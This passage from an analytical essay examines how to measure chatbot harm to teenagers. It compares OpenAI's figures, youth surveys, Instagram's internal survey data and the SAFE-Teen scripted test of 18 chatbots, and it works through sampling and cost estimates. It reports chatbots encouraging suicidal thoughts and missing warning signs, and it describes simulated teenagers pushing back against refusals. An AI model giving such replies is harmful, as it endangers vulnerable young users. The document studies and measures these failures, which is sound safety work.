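The survey result closest to OpenAI's category is the 13.0% of young users who told Hinduja and Patchin that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Even over the same period, the two figures would differ because OpenAI counts what users write, while the survey counts how chatbots reply. If 20.9% of users showed signs of suicidal intent at some point in three years and one in five of them got an encouraging reply, the rate comparable to the survey's would be 4.2%. The survey would also include teenagers who had shown no explicit sign of suicidal intent before a chatbot encouraged it.

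The populations differ too. OpenAI's figure covers people worldwide who used ChatGPT in a particular week, while the survey covers Americans who have ever used any chatbot, including companion apps.

OpenAI's figure also covers all ages. If teenagers showed signs of suicidal intent at twice the average rate, 37% of them would do so over three years, and one in five of those would be 7.5% of users. Companion apps, vague wording or false answers could explain the rest of the gap to 13.0%. But nobody has measured the one in five or the doubled rate. We could make the figures match exactly by choosing other values, so a match would be weak evidence that either figure is right.

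### Instagram's two sets of numbers

Instagram had a similar gap between its survey results and its published rates. In 2021 it asked a random sample of users about bad experiences in the past seven days. Arturo Bejar disclosed some of the results to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). He had led safety work at Facebook until 2015 and later consulted for Instagram's well-being team for two years.

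In the survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram within the week. Instagram's researchers first put this at 24.4%. They also found that 21.8% of this age group had been bullied, though later results were 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls.

Meta, which owns Instagram, published much smaller numbers. In its report for the third quarter of 2021, it estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram.

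Part of the gap arises because Meta's rate is per view of content and a survey's rate is per teenager. If a teenager sees 1,000 posts and comments in a week and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being bullying, the chance of seeing at least one is 39%. Meta's rate and a survey's rate could therefore differ several hundredfold even if they used the same definition of bullying.

Meta and the survey used different definitions. Meta counted only content that broke its rules, and Bejar testified that in his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically break the rules. In half of the cases that teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. For example, a party photo could upset a girl whose friends hadn't invited her, but no moderator would remove it. A measure based on views of posts would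 also miss private messages, where more than two thirds of the unwanted advances reported in the survey took place.

Users' own complaints revealed even less. According to Bejar, 51% of users had a bad experience in a given week, 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it removed. Out of every 100,000 users, then, 510 reported content and about 10 got it removed.

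The 51% isn't a rate of harm, because the survey asked each user about five problems drawn at random from a list of 22 that included too many ads and app crashes. The 13% for unwanted advances is more informative because it concerns one serious experience.

Lawsuits later made more of the survey public. Claims Journal (2026) reports that, according to a court filing, nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram. Shepparton News adds that about 8% of that age group had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Meta pointed out that the figure for sexual images came from a survey of users, not a review of posts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic".

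Mosseri's objection is reasonable for rare experiences, but a rate of 13% would require many false answers. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the true share would still be 10.7%.

*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the deal settled the claims of 47 states and ended the trial without a jury verdict. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations. The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data, but the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Bejar, who testified at the trial, argues that someone other than Meta must measure the harm and that the measure must capture what young people experience.

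Chatbot companies could repeat Meta's mistake if they publish only how often replies break their own guidelines, which doesn't measure how often replies do harm. Instagram's survey is a good model in one respect. The company could link users' answers to its records of how they used the app, and a chatbot company could similarly link answers to the conversations themselves.

### Where scripted tests fit

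In a scripted test, researchers send a chatbot invented messages and grade its replies. These tests estimate the chance of a bad reply to a risky prompt, but not how often young people send such prompts.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest tests of this kind. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the researchers expanded these into 983 variants, which differed, for example, in whether the simulated teenager accepted the chatbot's suggestion to tell a parent. One language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot models, and another graded the chatbots on 22 safety criteria. The criteria covered missed warning signs as well as harmful advice, so they fit the definition of a harmful interaction fairly well.

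Chatbots failed 43.3% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 14.0% for the best model to 62.4% for the worst. The overall rate fell to 24.9% when the researchers added an instruction that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first. The instruction cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

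Mock and colleagues graded each criterion only where it applied, and counted a chatbot as failing it in a scenario if it failed in any variant, so the 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. If each scenario had nine variants, each with an independent 6% chance of failure, the chatbot would fail at least once in 43% of scenarios. When the researchers compared individual variants, the failure rate without the added instruction was 19.9% if the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% if they declined it.

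To estimate a rate for real users, researchers would multiply the prompt rate (the share of users who have a risky conversation) by the failure rate. Suppose that 2% of teenage users have a conversation like those in SAFE-Teen in a given month, and that the chatbot fails in 20% of them. Then 0.4% of users, or four in 1,000, have a harmful interaction that month. The 20% is close to a measured value, but the 2% is invented. A prompt rate of 0.2% would give a result of 0.04%, and a prompt rate of 10% would give 2%.

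The mix of conversations also matters. Suppose the 2% consists of 1.8% that ask about an everyday medicine and get a bad answer 5% of the time, and 0.2% that hint at suicide and get one 50% of the time. The overall rate of bad answers is 0.09% + 0.10%, or 0.19%. A test with equal numbers of both would have an average failure rate of 27.5%, and multiplying that by 2% would give 0.55%, almost three times the correct rate. Researchers therefore need a prompt rate and a failure rate for each kind of conversation. Company logs or donated transcripts could supply the prompt rates.

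Real teenagers may also behave differently from simulated ones. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points, so the true failure rate depends on how often real teenagers push back. Clinicians found the simulated messages realistic, but no adolescents checked them. The conversations had at most 20 exchanges, and the researchers had to approximate the hidden instructions that companies use for young users.

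Grading can also change the measured size of an improvement. The grader could mark a reply as passing, failing or partly meeting a criterion. On emotional dependence, the failure rate fell from 54% to 15% with the added instruction, while the share of partly adequate replies rose from 42% to 67%. If partly adequate replies counted as failures, the failure rate would have fallen from 96% to 82%.

### A study that could settle more

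A better study would collect several kinds of evidence from the same young people. Researchers could draw a random sample from school rolls, let parents opt out, and add children who are taught at home or live in care. Each participant would fill in a questionnaire alone. It would contain trap items and specific questions about what a chatbot had written in the past four weeks and the past year. A random subsample would share their chat histories if they and their parents consented. Clinicians would code the conversations without knowing the young person's answers or which company made the chatbot.

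Researchers would then survey everyone again after six and twelve months, since a transcript can show a harmful interaction but seldom the injury that follows. Proving that the chatbot caused an injury would still require one of the causal designs described earlier.

The number of participants depends on how rare the experience is. For a 95% margin of error, the formula is:

participants needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

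| True rate | Margin of error | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±2 points | about 860 |
| 1% | ±0.3 points | about 4,200 |
| 0.15% | ±0.05 points | about 23,000 |

These numbers apply to a simple random sample in which everyone takes part and answers correctly. A sample of whole school classes would have to be larger, because classmates tend to have similar experiences.

A smaller survey that finds no cases can't rule out a rare harm. The usual rule of thumb is to divide three by the sample size to get the highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding no cases. For a survey of 1,000 young people, that is 0.3%, or twice OpenAI's weekly rate. If the true rate were that high, the survey would still have a 5% chance of finding no cases.

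At a rate of 0.15%, even a survey of 23,000 people would include only about 35 true cases. If one in 1,000 of the other participants wrongly answered "yes", that would add about 23 false cases. A yearly rate would be easier to measure. If it were 7.5%, a survey of about 2,700 people would have a margin of error of one percentage point, although participants would have to recall events from a whole year.

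### Correcting the survey with transcripts

Researchers can use the transcripts to estimate how many "yes" and "no" answers are wrong. In the invented example below, 10,000 teenagers answer a question about harmful interactions in the past year. Clinicians then read the chat histories of a random 200 who said yes and a random 400 who said no.

| Answer | Teenagers | Histories read | Harmful interaction found | Estimated cases among all 10,000 |
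|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 800 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 400 |
| No | 9,200 | 400 | 8 (2%) | 184 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 108 | 584 |

The survey alone gives a rate of 8%, and the corrected rate is 5.8%. Dividing the 108 cases by the 600 histories would give 18%, which is far too high because the researchers deliberately read more histories from teenagers who said yes.

In the same table, the question detected 400 of the 584 estimated cases, a sensitivity of 68%, and wrongly counted 400 of the 9,416 non-cases as cases, a false-positive rate of 4.2%. Other researchers could use these rates to correct surveys with the same wording if their respondents were similar.

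The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is about 4.4% to 7.2%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the eight cases among the teenagers who said no, because each of them represents 23 others. If clinicians read 1,600 histories from this group instead of 400 and again found cases in 2%, the margin of error would shrink from 1.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

This method works badly for very rare harms. If clinicians found no cases in the 400 "no" histories, the rate in that group could still be as high as 0.75%, or 69 teenagers. Those teenagers alone would make up 0.7% of the sample, several times the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. A classifier could help by picking out suspicious histories for clinicians to read, as long as they also read a random selection of the rest.

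The clinicians will make mistakes too. Bejar's experience at Facebook showed that outsiders can see nothing wrong with something that deeply upset a teenager. Three clinicians could read each history separately, as three did for 30 simulated conversations in a study by Mock and colleagues. At least two of the three chose the same category in 612 of 658 judgements, but most of the judgements were about whether a criterion applied at all, which is easier than judging a reply. The researchers could also ask the teenager about conversations the clinicians disagreed on.

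### Privacy, the duty to act and cost

Chat histories can contain a friend's secrets, a family's address or a confession to a crime. Researchers could remove names on the teenager's own device and let clinicians read the text only on a secure computer. The researchers would also need legal protection against demands to hand over the transcripts, because families and companies are already in court over such conversations.

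A company could instead let outside researchers work on its own systems. Bejar rejects the claim that this must violate users' privacy. When he worked at Facebook, the company regularly gave outside experts access to data under the same privacy rules it had to follow.

Clinicians who find a current suicide plan or signs of abuse would have to act. The researchers would have to explain this before anyone shared a transcript. They would also need someone to check new histories quickly, because a warning read six months later is of little use. Where it was safe, a clinician could speak to the teenager before contacting anyone else.

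This duty would probably discourage some of the teenagers who most need help. Mock and colleagues cite research in which adolescents often feared that their parents would find out if they told a provider about self-harm. If teenagers in the worked example who had a harmful interaction were half as likely as others to share their histories, the true rate would be 8.9% rather than 5.8%. Researchers could look for this bias by comparing the questionnaires of teenagers who shared their histories with those of teenagers who refused. The questionnaire could stay anonymous for everyone outside the subsample and end with details of confidential help.

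The cost would depend mostly on recruitment. At an assumed $50 per completed questionnaire, 10,000 would cost $500,000 and 23,000 would cost $1.15 million. If three clinicians each spent an hour on each of the 600 histories at $100 an hour, the coding would cost $180,000. Reading another 1,200 would add $360,000. Follow-up surveys, secure computers and staff who can respond to emergencies would cost extra.

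### The Understanding America Study

Some of this already exists in the Understanding America Study, a survey panel run by the University of Southern California. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*, used it to survey a probability-based sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 between February and December 2025. The questions covered bad experiences in the past four weeks, both online and offline, and 20 platforms ranging from TikTok to email.

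| Experience in the past four weeks | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual images | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Violent imagery | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Content encouraging self-harm | 9.6% | 5.1% |

Forgetting is less of a problem over a four-week period than in surveys that ask whether something has "ever" happened. The offline questions also help check for false answers. Only 1.6% reported violent imagery offline, so at most about 1.6% can have said yes to everything, although others may have exaggerated only their online experiences.

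Lee and colleagues also found that 42.8% of TikTok users said the platform had disrupted their sleep, compared with 28.3% for Instagram and 0.6% for email. Some of that difference may come from who uses each platform and for how long. The answers also depend on teenagers correctly identifying what kept them awake.

Researchers could ask the same questions about ChatGPT, Character.AI and other chatbots, then invite some respondents to share their conversations. *Cell Phone School Policies* (Rapaport, Saavedra and colleagues, 2025) already used the panel to study what students and parents thought of phone rules at school.

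The sample would have to be much larger. With 482 teenagers, the margin of error on the 9.6% is at least 2.6 percentage points. If 9% of the teenagers used Character.AI, as in Pew's survey, the sample would include about 43 users. Even if none of the 43 reported a harmful interaction, the true rate among Character.AI users could be as high as 7%.
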